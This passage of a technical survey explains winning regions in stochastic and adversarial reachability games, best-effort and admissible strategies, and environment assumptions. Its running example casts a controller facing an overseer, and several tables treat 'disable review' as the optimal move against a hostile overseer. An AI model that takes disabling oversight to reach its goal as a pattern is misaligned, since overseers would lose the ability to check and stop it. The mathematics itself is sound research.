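Reaching the goal with probability 1 can take a very long time. If each review at state 4 ends in approval with probability p, independently of the others, n reviews in a row all end in a hold with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. From state 3, the controller therefore succeeds within n reviews with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Approval probability p | Average number of reviews | Reviews needed for 0.95 | Reviews needed for 0.99 |
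|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 459 |

State 3 is in the almost-sure region in every row, but at one review a day, a controller with p = 0.01 would take about ten months to reach a 95% chance of success.

The wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose the task needs 20 approvals in a row, and any hold sends the controller back to the start. If each review ends in approval with probability 1/2, the controller needs 2²¹ − 2 reviews on average, or about 2.1 million, even though the process can be modeled with about 40 states.

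With a deadline, the probabilities matter even inside the almost-sure region. If the controller in state 3 has time for only ten reviews, its probability of success is 0.999 when p = 0.5 but below 0.1 when p = 0.01.

A deadline can also change which strategy is best. Suppose the controller may disable review at state 1, and each review at state 2 approves with probability p. Without a deadline, a controller that always submits reaches g with probability 1, so disabling review cannot improve its chances. Now suppose it must finish within ten moves, which is enough for five reviews. If it always submits, it succeeds with probability 0.97 when p = 0.5 and 0.05 when p = 0.01. If it submits up to four times and then disables review, it always finishes on time, so disabling review now improves its chances.

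### Adding an opponent to chance

An environment may contain both chance and an opponent. A variant of the example is a turn-based stochastic game in which the overseer is hostile at states 2 and 4, while the decision at state 6 is random and stops the controller with probability 0.1.

The deletion algorithm needs two changes. Step 1 must delete every state from which the opponent can reduce the controller's chance of success to 0. These are the states outside the attractor of g when the controller also chooses the chance moves, because there the controller would fail even with perfect luck. Step 2 must delete an opponent state, like a chance state, if even one of its moves leads to a deleted state. Bertrand and colleagues show that the running time is still O(n × m).

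In the variant, step 1 deletes 3, 4 and d, because the overseer can hold at state 4 forever. Step 2 then deletes 6, which leaves {g, 1, 2, 5, 7}. The region is the same for a fully hostile overseer, but the values differ. State 6 has value 0.9 here and 0 against a hostile overseer.

The equations for the values need one more line, which sets each opponent state's value to the minimum of its successors' values. Chatterjee and Henzinger report that the best probabilities the two players can guarantee always add up to 1. At state 6 of the variant, the controller can guarantee success with probability 0.9, and the opponent can guarantee failure with probability 0.1.

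Both players can again play optimally without memory or randomization. For games with simultaneous moves, *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) gives a new proof that on finite graphs a single memoryless strategy, possibly randomized, is optimal from every state where the controller has an optimal strategy. The controller has no optimal strategy from the state behind the hill in Hide-or-Run.

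Computing the exact values is harder than computing the almost-sure region. Zielonka describes a method due to Hoffman and Karp, which gradually improves a controller strategy:

1. Choose any memoryless controller strategy.
2. Find the opponent's best reply and the resulting values. With the controller's strategy fixed, this is an MDP for the opponent, which linear programming can solve.
3. Wherever the controller could move to a state with a higher value than its current one, switch to the successor with the highest value. Leave its other choices unchanged.
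4. Return to step 2 until there is nothing left to improve.

In the variant, suppose the controller begins by always submitting. The overseer's best reply is always to hold. States 1 and 2 then have value 0, states 6 and 7 have value 0.9, and state 5 has value 1. The controller can improve at states 1 and 7 by moving to state 5. After it switches, states 1, 2 and 7 have value 1, and it cannot improve further.

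The values never fall from one round to the next, and there are only finitely many memoryless strategies, so the method eventually stops. But the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of states, so this argument does not show that the method stops quickly.

A memoryless controller strategy can serve as a proof that a state's value is at least θ, because fixing the strategy leaves an MDP that can be solved in polynomial time. A memoryless opponent strategy can prove in the same way that the value is below θ. The threshold problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, which suggests that it is not NP-complete. As of 2023, however, researchers knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for it.

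### Carrying strategies over from MDPs

MDPs are easier to analyse than games with an opponent, and some results about them remain true after an opponent is added. By an earlier theorem, if both players have optimal memoryless deterministic strategies in every MDP, they also have them in every turn-based stochastic game. Reachability goals meet this condition.

The theorem guarantees the same type of strategy, but the strategy itself can differ. Always submitting from state 1 is optimal against a random overseer but never succeeds against one that always holds. The controller still needs no memory against the hostile overseer, but it has to disable review.

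Dantam and Mayr (2026) show in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* that the theorem fails for strategies that use lotteries. They construct a goal for which both players have optimal memoryless strategies with lotteries in every MDP, but the controller needs infinite memory to play optimally in some games with an opponent, even when there are no chance states.

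They also study goals about long-run average rewards. In one family of games, the controller must keep 2k averages above zero. It needs no memory in any MDP with such a goal, but against an opponent it needs at least 2ᵏ memory states. Another goal combines a single positive average with a parity condition, which gives each state a numbered colour and requires the highest colour that recurs forever to be even. The controller again needs no memory in an MDP if it may randomize its choices, and against an opponent it needs only as many memory states as there are even colours. These results don't affect plain reachability goals, but if an engineer adds a requirement about long-run performance, a memoryless controller may not be enough.

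Combining several goals causes further difficulties. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) considers goals of reaching some states or staying within others, where each goal must hold either with probability 1 or with positive probability. If every goal needs only positive probability and the controller can achieve each one separately, it can achieve them all by choosing one at random at the start and playing a strategy for that goal.

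In general, the controller must remember which target sets it has already visited. With ten target sets, a direct encoding needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of every state. Graf and colleagues prove that deciding whether the controller can meet all its goals is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. They also show that in each of these games, one player or the other can always win.

This is no longer true if the requirements can combine "and", "or" and "not" freely, as in "if the environment meets its assumptions, the controller must meet its guarantees". In some of these games, neither player has a winning strategy. Deciding whether the controller has one is NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Graf and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can decide it in general.

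## Computing the region with a cooperative environment, and best-effort strategies

If the overseer is helpful, the controller can succeed from any state that has a path to g, whoever owns the states along the way. The algorithm searches backwards from g, as the attractor algorithm does, but one good move is now enough at every state, including the overseer's. With W₀ = T,

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∪ { s : some state of E(s) is in Wₖ }.

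In the example, states 2, 4, 5 and 6 join in the first round because each has a move to g. States 1, 3 and 7 join in the second round because each has a move to one of those four. State d never joins because its only move leads back to itself. The cooperative region therefore contains eight of the nine states, all except d.

The round in which a state joins equals the length of its shortest path to g. The search follows each arrow at most once, so it takes linear time. The search treats submitting work and disabling review alike, because the paths 1, 2, g and 1, 5, g have the same length, as do 7, 6, g and 7, 5, g.

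### Two helpful agents can still fail

Cooperative winning requires a controller strategy and an environment strategy, chosen jointly, that together reach the goal. Two agents that share the goal but choose their strategies separately may fail to reach it even when such a pair exists.

Suppose a robot and a person take turns pushing a trolley one metre along a corridor. The trolley starts in the middle, three metres from an exit at either end, and the robot pushes first. Every position is in the cooperative region, and three pushes in the same direction are enough. The outcome depends on whether their plans match:

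| | Person always pushes left | Person always pushes right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot always pushes left | out on the left after three pushes | back and forth forever |
| Robot always pushes right | back and forth forever | out on the right after three pushes |

Watching each other may not help, because if both notice the problem and switch direction at the same time, their plans still don't match. The robot could instead toss a coin to choose a direction whenever the trolley is in the middle, and push it out whenever it is one metre from an exit. The robot would then succeed with probability 1 against either of the person's plans in the table. It would still fail against a person who always pushed the trolley back to the middle, so the starting position is not in the sure-winning region.

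The same assumption can be made when moves have costs. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) defines the cooperative value of a game as the lowest total cost that any pair of strategies achieves. Computing it is a shortest-path problem, as though one player made all the moves.

### Winning, pending and losing states

The hostile and cooperative regions together divide the states into three classes, which Muvvala and colleagues call winning, pending and losing.

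| Class | Can the controller reach g? | States in the example |
|---|---|---|
| winning | yes, whatever the overseer does | g, 1, 2, 5, 7 |
| pending | only if the overseer helps | 3, 4, 6 |
| losing | no, even with help | d |

A controller cannot move from a pending state to a winning one, because a controller state with such a move would already be winning. Only the environment can make that move, as the overseer does when it approves at state 4 or 6. However, a controller can move from a pending state to a losing one if the graph allows it, and so lose its chance of reaching the goal.

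### Best-effort strategies

No strategy guarantees success from a pending state, but some are better than others. For a fixed starting state, one strategy *dominates* another if it reaches the goal against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against. It *strictly* dominates the other if it also reaches the goal against at least one environment strategy that the other fails against. A *best-effort strategy* is one that no strategy strictly dominates. As *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) explains, a controller using a strictly dominated strategy is not doing its best, because it could succeed against a strictly larger set of environment strategies.

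The controller has only one move at state 3. Suppose it could also wait, which would leave it at 3, or give up, which would take it to d. A controller that submits once and then gives up reaches g only if the overseer approves the first submission. Always submitting succeeds both in that case and when the overseer approves later, so it strictly dominates submitting once.

Requiring a best-effort strategy rules out giving up but still allows pointless delay. For example, waiting a hundred times and then always submitting is a best-effort strategy. The overseer's strategy can depend on the history, so one possible overseer approves only submissions that follow a hundred waits, and always submitting fails against that overseer.

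Aminof and colleagues describe a simple way to construct a best-effort strategy, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin:

- In a winning state, follow a memoryless sure-winning strategy.
- In a pending state, follow a memoryless cooperative strategy, such as a shortest path to the goal.
- In a losing state, make any move.

No strategy strictly dominates the constructed one, because another strategy gains nothing at the point where it first makes a different move. If the state at that point is winning, the constructed strategy is certain to succeed, so the other cannot do better. If the state is losing, both fail.

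If the state is pending, some environment strategy helps the constructed strategy reach the goal. The other strategy's move cannot lead into the winning region, so the environment can block the goal after that move. One environment strategy can do both, because its response can depend on the controller's move. Against that environment strategy, the constructed strategy succeeds and the other fails, so the other does not dominate it.

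This construction works on every finite graph, so a best-effort strategy always exists. If the graph's states are listed explicitly, the construction uses only the two backward searches and takes linear time.

In the example, the construction gives these moves:

| Controller state | Class | Best-effort move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | winning | to 5 (disable review) |
| 3 | pending | to 4 (submit) |
| 5 | winning | to g (complete the task) |
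| 7 | winning | to 5 (disable review) |

From a winning state, the best-effort strategies are exactly the sure-winning ones. Always submitting from state 1 is therefore not a best-effort strategy, because it fails if the overseer always holds. Submitting at state 7 is not a best-effort move either, even if the overseer would almost certainly approve. A best-effort controller relies on the overseer's help only where it cannot guarantee success without that help.

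The same approach works for more complicated goals. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) studies goals written in LTLf, a logic for describing finite sequences of events. Finding a best-effort strategy for such a goal is as hard as finding a winning one. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time required can grow doubly exponentially. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018) relates undominated strategies to the weakest assumptions that the environment can satisfy and under which a controller can meet its specification.

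### Best effort in a random environment

An engineer may know that an environment is random without knowing its probabilities. *Beyond Strong-Cyclic* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that wants to win money at a casino. Someone offers it a stake that it can use only to place one of two bets, both with unknown odds. The agent cannot tell which bet is better, but either gives it some chance of winning, while refusing the stake gives it none.

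After every history, a *stochastic best-effort* strategy must succeed with probability 1 if any strategy can, and otherwise with positive probability if that is possible. The definition considers only whether the probability of success is 0, 1 or in between. Every strategy that maximizes this probability is therefore best-effort, but a best-effort strategy can be far from optimal. For example, if the only choice is between a bet that wins with probability 1/10 and one that wins with probability 7/10, placing either bet is best-effort.

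An optimal strategy may not exist if the probabilities change over time. In another example from the same paper, the agent can gamble once, at any time it chooses. The probability of success is 1/3 at first, then 2/5, then 3/7, and keeps rising towards 1/2. Waiting one more step always improves the odds, but an agent that waits forever never succeeds. Gambling at any fixed time is a best-effort strategy.

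Best-effort strategies are less sensitive than optimal ones to errors in the probabilities. *Beyond Strong-Cyclic* proves that a finite-memory strategy that is best-effort for one set of probabilities is also best-effort for every other set with the same possible moves, as long as the probabilities of those moves stay above some fixed minimum. An engineer can therefore assign equal probabilities to the possible outcomes of each action and compute an optimal strategy for the resulting MDP. That strategy may not be optimal for the real probabilities, but it is still best-effort.

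*Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) defines the same idea by dominance. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy is at least as likely to succeed under every set of probabilities and more likely under some. The paper proves that such strategies exist for all Borel goals, a very broad class that includes reachability. For goals in temporal logic, finding one is no harder than finding an optimal strategy for known probabilities.

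In the example, always submitting from state 1 becomes a best-effort strategy once the overseer is random. At state 7, a best-effort controller disables review in both models.

### Admissible strategies when moves have costs

So far, dominance has depended only on whether the controller reaches the goal. Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian also give each controller move a positive cost, such as the energy a robot uses, and assign infinite cost to any play that never reaches the goal. They call a strategy *admissible* if no other strategy has a cost that is no higher against every environment strategy and lower against at least one. Without costs, admissible and best-effort strategies are the same.

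Suppose that in the example, submitting costs 1, disabling review costs 9 and completing the task from state 5 costs 1. From state 7, disabling review leads to a total cost of 10, whatever the overseer does. Submitting costs only 1 if the overseer approves, but the controller fails if the overseer stops it. Neither strategy dominates the other, so both are admissible.

Submitting is now admissible because it could save 9, although it was strictly dominated when costs were not counted. It would remain admissible however unlikely approval was, because dominance does not depend on probabilities. Muvvala and colleagues call such behaviour overly optimistic, since the controller gives up certain success for a chance to save effort.

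To prevent this, they define *admissible winning* strategies, which are admissible and also guarantee the goal from every point where some strategy can. In the example, such a strategy must disable review at state 7. The definition also excludes wasteful ways of winning. In a small game in the paper, two strategies guarantee success at a cost of at most 10, but only one of them is admissible winning, because it can finish at a lower cost if the environment helps. A third strategy costs 1 with immediate help but may never reach the goal, so it is admissible but not winning.

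Admissible winning strategies always exist, and a controller following one still tries to reach the goal from outside the winning region. But it may need memory to find all such strategies. If the controller passes up a guaranteed cost, a lower cost must still be possible, so the moves it can make in a state may depend on how it got there. To compute the strategies, Muvvala and colleagues set a budget, list every play within it as a branch of a tree, and check the controller's choices along each branch. This takes polynomial time if the budget is fixed.

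### Gridworld and robot-arm demonstrations

In a gridworld example, a robot and another agent take turns moving one square. The robot has to reach a goal square without meeting the other agent, and both must avoid lava. Each robot move uses one unit of its budget. In one layout, the robot needs a budget of 12 to guarantee reaching the goal, and an admissible winning strategy then takes the longer route. With a budget of 5, the robot's only admissible strategies depend on the other agent's cooperation.

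In a second layout, the robot starts in a winning state. An admissible strategy may go north, which keeps success certain, or west into the pending region. The admissible winning strategy goes north, then takes a shorter route if the other agent stays out of the way. A best-effort strategy might take the longer route even then, because it ignores costs.

In the robot-arm demonstration, the robot's goal is to build an arch from two boxes with either a box or a cylinder on top. A person may return blocks to their original places. Each robot action costs 1, except that moving the cylinder costs 2, and the budget is 13. The robot has no winning strategy because the person can undo its work indefinitely, but with an admissible strategy it keeps trying. Some admissible strategies use the cylinder, but those with the lowest cooperative cost use the box because moving it costs less.

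In another arm task, the robot chooses between an area that only it can reach and an area that takes less effort to use but is shared with a person. The admissible winning strategy places the box in the robot's own area. An admissible strategy can instead use the shared area, where the person could make the task impossible to complete. In the demonstration, the person cooperates and the robot completes the task with less effort.

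These scenarios show that the definitions lead to different behaviour. But Muvvala and colleagues report no success rates against a range of human partners, so an engineer cannot tell from the results how often optimism would help.

### Choosing among strategies in pending states

Admissibility gives little guidance in pending states. Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), in *Admissibility Over Winning*, prove that every controller move that stays in the pending region belongs to some admissible strategy. They therefore add further requirements:

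1. In the winning region, use a strategy with the lowest guaranteed cost and, among those, one with the lowest cost if the environment helps.
2. In the pending region, use a *safe* admissible strategy if there is one. It never allows the play to enter a losing state, and it leaves at least one way to reach the goal.
3. If no safe strategy exists, be *hopeful*. Assume that the environment will not choose moves into losing states, and minimize the worst-case cost under that assumption.

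In the example, submitting from state 3 is safe because a hold never makes g unreachable. From state 6, no strategy is safe because the overseer can stop the controller, so reaching g depends on the overseer's approval.

In one demonstration, a robot must dry and arrange three objects. A person can move one of them out of the robot's reach, which makes the task impossible. The robot has no safe strategy at first, so it acts hopefully and picks up that object. A safe strategy then exists, and the robot moves the object to a location from which it can still complete the task whatever the person does next, provided the person eventually helps. The combined model of the workspace and the task has 22,545 states, and the slowest of the four strategy computations took about 24 seconds on average.

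A robot that acts on the chance that the person will cooperate can still make odd choices. At the start, for example, it could have gone to a different object, which makes sense only if the person moves the first one somewhere useful.

### Computing both regions for large planning problems

Planning problems usually describe each state by the facts that are true in it. FONDANT, the planner that Aminof and colleagues introduced in 2026, computes the sure-winning and cooperative regions without listing every state.

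FONDANT accepts only problems in which goals and actions may require facts to be true but never false, so extra true facts never prevent a win. For example, if a robot can win when it is holding the parcel and the door is open, it can still win if the light is also on. FONDANT therefore stores only the smallest sets of facts from which the controller can win.

FONDANT applies the two backward searches to these sets, starting with the facts in the goal. It stops once the sure-winning region covers the initial state, and it computes the cooperative region only if this never happens. It also skips some sets of facts that cannot occur in any play from the initial state, so the regions it returns may omit unreachable states.

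Aminof and colleagues tested FONDANT on 222 strong-planning problems in eight families, with limits of 30 minutes and 16 GiB of memory per problem. FONDANT solved all 213 problems that have a strong plan, taking at most 12.2 seconds on each, while the earlier planners PR2 and FOND-SAT solved 204 and 162. The other nine problems have no strong plan but can be won if the environment cooperates. FONDANT took at most 3.8 seconds on each of these to prove that no strong plan exists.

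On the 204 problems that both FONDANT and PR2 solved, FONDANT averaged 0.50 seconds and PR2 averaged 24.1. This difference comes from two families on which PR2 was very slow. PR2 was faster on average in the other six families, where both planners solved most problems in less than a second.

For the comparison, Aminof and colleagues modified two families of problems. In the first, they removed the possibility that some actions have no effect. In the second, they removed the possibility that an attempt to change a tyre fails. Before these changes, none of the 15 problems in the first family had a strong plan, and only 3 of the 15 in the second did, because a hostile environment could make such an action fail every time. After the changes, the numbers rose to 15 and 12.

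The best-effort tests used 47 problems published with BeSyftP, an earlier planner by De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu. The planners classified the initial states as follows:

| | Winning | Pending | Losing | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FONDANT | 36 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| BeSyftP | 28 | 4 | 2 | 13 |

FONDANT and BeSyftP agreed on all 34 problems that both answered. FONDANT averaged 0.30 seconds on these and BeSyftP averaged 75.0 seconds, although BeSyftP was faster on seven small test problems. BeSyftP also accepts goals in temporal logic, so some of FONDANT's speed advantage may come from handling only reachability goals. Only eight of the problems FONDANT answered start in a pending state, so the benchmark gives limited evidence about cases where best-effort planning differs from strong planning.

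## Comparing the regions and reading off the constraints on the controller

Against a hostile overseer, the controller in the example wins from states g, 1, 2, 5 and 7. With a random overseer it also wins from states 3 and 4, and with a helpful one it wins from state 6 as well. On every finite graph, as in this example, the sure-winning region lies inside the almost-sure region, which lies inside the cooperative region.

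### Why the regions are nested

If a controller strategy wins surely from some state, it reaches g on every play that can occur in a hostile environment. These include every play that can occur in a random environment, since the opponent could choose the same moves. The strategy therefore also reaches g with probability 1 when the environment is random.

If a strategy reaches g with probability 1 in a random environment, at least one possible play reaches g, because otherwise the probability would be 0. A cooperative environment can choose the moves of that play, so the starting state is in the cooperative region.

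The second argument assumes only a probability above 0, so it also shows that every positively winning state is in the cooperative region. Conversely, every state in the cooperative region is positively winning, because every helpful route has a positive probability by the earlier bound for MDPs. The two regions are therefore equal whenever every environment move has some chance of occurring.

In the example, the cooperative and positive-probability regions both contain every state except d. But if the overseer approved at state 6 with probability 0, state 6 would be only in the cooperative region.

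### Loops and dead ends

Sure and almost-sure winning differ because of cycles. If a graph has no cycles except the loops at final states, as in the earlier example of Boolean circuits, there are only finitely many plays, and any possible play that misses g has positive probability. Winning with probability 1 then means winning on every play.

A fixed deadline has the same effect. Whether the controller reaches g within N moves depends only on the first N moves, which can go in finitely many ways, so a controller that meets the deadline with probability 1 meets it on every play. De Alfaro and colleagues prove a related result for games with simultaneous moves: sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide when the goal concerns only the next state or requires the play to stay within a set forever. A play that fails such a goal does so after finitely many moves.

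With a random overseer and a deadline of k moves, the controller can be certain of success exactly from the states of rank at most k in the attractor:

| Deadline | States from which the controller meets it with probability 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 moves | g |
| 1 move | g, 5 |
| 2 moves | g, 1, 5, 7 |
| 3 moves or more | g, 1, 2, 5, 7 |

Success by a fixed deadline is never certain from state 3, however late the deadline, because the overseer might hold every submission until time runs out. Requiring such certainty therefore gives the adversarial region, even if the environment is random.

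Without a deadline, every state that is in the almost-sure region but not in the sure-winning one can lead into a loop. If the controller follows an almost-sure winning strategy from such a state, some possible play never reaches g. This play stays in the almost-sure region, which is finite, so it visits some state infinitely often. In the example, it alternates between 3 and 4.

Not every loop creates a gap. States 1 and 2 also form a loop, but the controller can leave it at state 1 by disabling review, so both states are in the sure-winning region. By contrast, only the overseer can end the loop between states 3 and 4.

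The almost-sure and cooperative regions differ because of dead ends. If every state has a path to g, the deletion algorithm deletes nothing, and both regions contain the whole graph. In the example, the dead end at d keeps state 6 out of the almost-sure region.

### Extracting the constraints

Once the region W is known, the constraints on the controller follow from two rules:

1. The controller must never move from a state in W to a state outside it. This is a safety constraint.
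2. The controller must not circle among the non-goal states of W forever. This is a progress constraint.

Against a hostile environment, a strategy wins from W exactly when it obeys both the safety constraint and the progress constraint. No environment move leads out of W, so obeying the safety constraint keeps the play inside. The progress constraint then ensures that the play reaches g instead of staying in W forever without reaching it. The same reasoning applies in a random environment if the progress constraint holds with probability 1.

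The rules give these constraints in the example:

| Overseer | Region | Forbidden controller moves | Submitting from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hostile | g, 1, 2, 5, 7 | 7 to 6 | allowed, but not forever |
| random | g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 7 to 6 | allowed without limit |
| helpful | g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | none | allowed without limit |

A hostile overseer could hold every submission from state 1, so the controller must eventually disable review. With a random overseer, the controller may keep submitting, since approval eventually comes with probability 1. With a helpful overseer, every controller move is allowed, because the only way into d is the overseer's move from state 6.

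Under the random model, the controller has a progress constraint only where random transitions cannot take it out of a loop. For example, if the controller could also wait at state 3, it would not be allowed to wait there forever.

### Constraints that leave the controller free to choose

A longer list of forbidden moves cannot replace the progress constraint. Against a hostile overseer, a controller at state 1 can win by submitting any finite number of times before it disables review. A list of allowed moves that permits another submission after any number of holds also permits submitting forever, which can fail. Forbidding submission would exclude many winning strategies.

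A *permissive* controller keeps as many of its options open as possible, and researchers have tried several definitions of the term. *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) traces the idea to Ramadge and Wonham (1987). One later definition requires a strategy to include the behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy. In the example, a controller meets this definition if it always disables review immediately, even though it never uses its freedom to submit.

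*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) instead describes a whole set of winning strategies with a *template*. Its safety part rules out the controller moves that leave the winning region. Its progress part consists of sets of moves called *live groups*. If a play visits the starting state of any move in a group infinitely often, it must also use some move in that group infinitely often.

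In the example, the move from 1 to 5 forms a live group. A controller that kept returning to state 1 forever without disabling review would violate this constraint. The controller may submit a thousand times before disabling review, and it may also reach g because the overseer approves. Anand and colleagues define live groups for goals that a play must visit infinitely often, but g is final, so reaching it once is enough.

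Their algorithm finds the groups by working backwards from the goal. It first adds the states from which play reaches the current set whatever the two players choose. It then collects the controller moves that lead into the enlarged set and adds the states where those moves start. It repeats these steps until it has covered the winning region. In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than the standard algorithm for solving the same game.

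Phalakarn and colleagues extend templates to almost-sure winning in games with both chance and an opponent. Their templates can also include *co-live* moves, which the controller may use only finitely often. Against a hostile overseer, making the move from 1 to 2 co-live could express the same constraint at state 1.

If success with probability 1 is enough, the controller can also satisfy the progress constraint by choosing moves at random. De Alfaro and colleagues show that it can choose uniformly among the moves that are certain to keep the play in the almost-sure region. At state 1, it tosses a coin to decide whether to submit or to disable review. Even a hostile overseer then loses with probability 1, although the coin could in principle land on submission every time.

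Templates are also useful when requirements change. If one move in a live group becomes unavailable, the controller can switch to another move in the group without solving the game again. The group at state 1 contains only the move to 5, so the controller would have no alternative there, and losing that move would shrink the sure-winning region to g, 5 and 7.

Templates for several goals can be combined if their constraints do not conflict. Anand and colleagues tested this with a tool called PeSTel on 1,400 benchmark games with several goals each. PeSTel found the full winning region in every game. It was significantly faster than an existing solver, GenZiel, when the goals arrived one at a time and their number grew. However, on other games the method can fail to find a solution that exists.

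### When a smaller region means stricter constraints

The sure-winning region lies inside the almost-sure region, so at a state in both, any move that leaves the almost-sure region also leaves the sure-winning region. Any move forbidden there under the random model is therefore also forbidden under the adversarial model.

The converse is false. Suppose the controller could also move from state 7 to state 3. This move would be allowed under the random model, because the overseer would eventually approve, but not under the adversarial model, because the overseer could hold forever.

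Outside the sure-winning region, however, the adversarial model places no useful constraints on the controller. In the earlier variant where the controller can give up at state 3, it must not do so under the random model, because submitting reaches g with probability 1. Under the adversarial model, both moves lead to losing states, so the constraints do not favor submitting. A smaller winning region therefore gives stricter constraints, but for fewer states. Best-effort strategies can provide some guidance for the remaining states.

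### Measuring the gaps by assumptions about the environment

We can also measure the gaps between the regions by asking what a controller must assume about a hostile environment to win surely from more states. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) studies this question for specifications that no system can satisfy in every environment.

Chatterjee and colleagues give an example from hardware design. A system must eventually grant every request, but it may not issue a grant in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. An environment that always sends the cancel signal makes this impossible. The designer could assume that the environment never sends it, but a system built on this assumption would ignore the signal. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore look for assumptions that restrict the environment as little as possible and do not restrict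 the system.

The method first forbids some environment moves, then requires some of the remaining ones to be fair. Both assumptions restrict only the environment's moves, so the controller cannot make them false.

### Forbidden environment moves

The safety assumption forbids every environment move that leaves the cooperative region. In the example, it forbids the overseer's move from 6 to d.

If the assumption has to work from every state in the cooperative region, this is the unique smallest set of moves that it can forbid. Each move in the set is necessary, because an environment that starts where the move is available could make it immediately and put g out of reach. Forbidding them all lets the controller keep the play inside the region, because every other environment move stays inside and the controller always has a move that does too. The assumption also excludes no successful plays,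 because g is unreachable once the environment makes a forbidden move.

Chatterjee and colleagues also claim that there is a unique smallest set for any single starting state in the cooperative region. Brenguier gives a counterexample in which the controller sends one of two signals and the environment must reply with the matching signal. Forbidding the wrong reply to just one signal is enough, because the controller can then send that signal. There are therefore two smallest sets, each containing one move. The starting state also matters in the nine-state example, because from state 7 the controller can disable review and so needs no assumption.

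Brenguier also objects to comparing assumptions by the number of moves they forbid. In a game from the 2008 paper, two assumptions each forbid one move. But forbidding the first move also makes the second one unreachable, so the first assumption rules out more plays. Brenguier therefore calls one assumption weaker than another if it allows every play the other allows, and others too.

This comparison is more informative, but it may not identify a single best assumption. In another of Brenguier's games, the controller can wait for any number of rounds before making a move to which the environment has a bad reply. For each n, one assumption rules out the bad reply only after exactly n rounds of waiting. None of these infinitely many assumptions can be weakened without becoming insufficient, and none is weaker than another.

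### Fair environment moves

Forbidding the move from 6 to d does not help at state 3, where the overseer can still hold forever, so the controller also needs a fairness assumption. Chatterjee and colleagues assume fairness only for a selected set of environment moves. At state 3, assuming fairness for the move from 4 to g is enough, because repeated submissions must then eventually lead to approval.

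Each assumption enlarges the sure-winning region:

| Assumption about the hostile overseer | Sure-winning region |
|---|---|
| none | g, 1, 2, 5, 7 |
| never moves from 6 to d | g, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 |
| approval at 4 is fair | g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
| both assumptions | g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The fairness assumption alone gives the almost-sure region, and both assumptions together give the cooperative region. On any finite graph, the safety assumption forbids the environment's moves out of the cooperative region, so the environment cannot force the play into a dead end. Treating all its remaining moves as fair then stops it from trapping the play in a loop. So once the safety assumption holds, some set of fair moves is always enough for a reachability goal.

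A single stop at state 6 would disprove the safety assumption, but no finite record could disprove the fairness assumption, because even after a thousand holds the next submission might be approved.

### Testing a fairness assumption with chance

Chatterjee and colleagues test whether a set of fair moves is sufficient by building a new game. They replace each environment state that has a fair move with a chance state. The chance state randomly selects either one of the fair moves or a copy of the original state, where the environment chooses the move. Each fair move then has a positive probability of being taken at every visit, so chance can replace fairness, as it did in MDPs. The set is sufficient if the controller wins almost surely in the new game.

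In the example, state 4 becomes a chance state that leads to g with probability 1/2 and otherwise lets the overseer choose. Always submitting from state 3 then reaches g with probability 1, so the assumption is sufficient.

The construction in the 2008 paper needs correcting because the copy offers only the moves that are not assumed to be fair. If the assumption listed only the hold at state 4, the overseer would have to approve whenever the play reached the copy. The test would then wrongly classify the assumption as sufficient, even though a real overseer could satisfy it by holding forever. Letting the copy offer all the environment's moves corrects the test.

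For goals that a play must visit infinitely often, the test takes quadratic time. The same bound applies to reachability when the goal state is final.

### Why the smallest set of fair moves is hard to find

Testing one set is fast, but there may be exponentially many sets to test. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard for goals that a play must visit infinitely often. A simplified version of their construction shows the same for reachability.

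The construction turns a logical formula into a game. For each variable a, there are two environment states, "a true" and "a false", where the environment can either move to g or stay. The environment begins by choosing a variable or a clause. The controller then moves to one of the chosen variable's two states, or to a state that would make the chosen clause true. The controller can be sure of reaching g only if the move to g from that state is fair.

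The environment can choose any variable, so at least one of each variable's two states needs a fair move to g. If the formula has n variables and only n fair moves are allowed, each variable gets exactly one, which assigns it a truth value. The environment can also choose any clause, so this assignment must make every clause true. Therefore, n fair moves can suffice exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and deciding satisfiability is a standard NP-complete problem.

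Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this difficulty by looking for a sufficient set from which no move can be removed without making it insufficient. They start with all the environment's moves and try removing each in turn, leaving it out if the remaining set is still sufficient. From state 3, this leaves only the move from 4 to g, whatever the order of removal. After the initial test, the procedure needs at most one test per environment move, because a move that is necessary in a larger set stays necessary when other moves are removed.

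The procedure does not always find a smallest set of fair moves. For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b)", two fair moves to g are enough, those from "a true" and "b true". But if the procedure removes the fair move from "b true" first, it has to keep three, those from "a true", "a false" and "b false".

For the hardware specification, the full method produces an assumption that lets the environment send the cancel signal, as long as it does not block a request forever. Chatterjee and colleagues used this assumption to synthesize a working system, although it was not the weakest possible. They could not express the assumption as a temporal logic formula, so they described it with an automaton, which may make it harder for a designer to judge whether the assumption is realistic.

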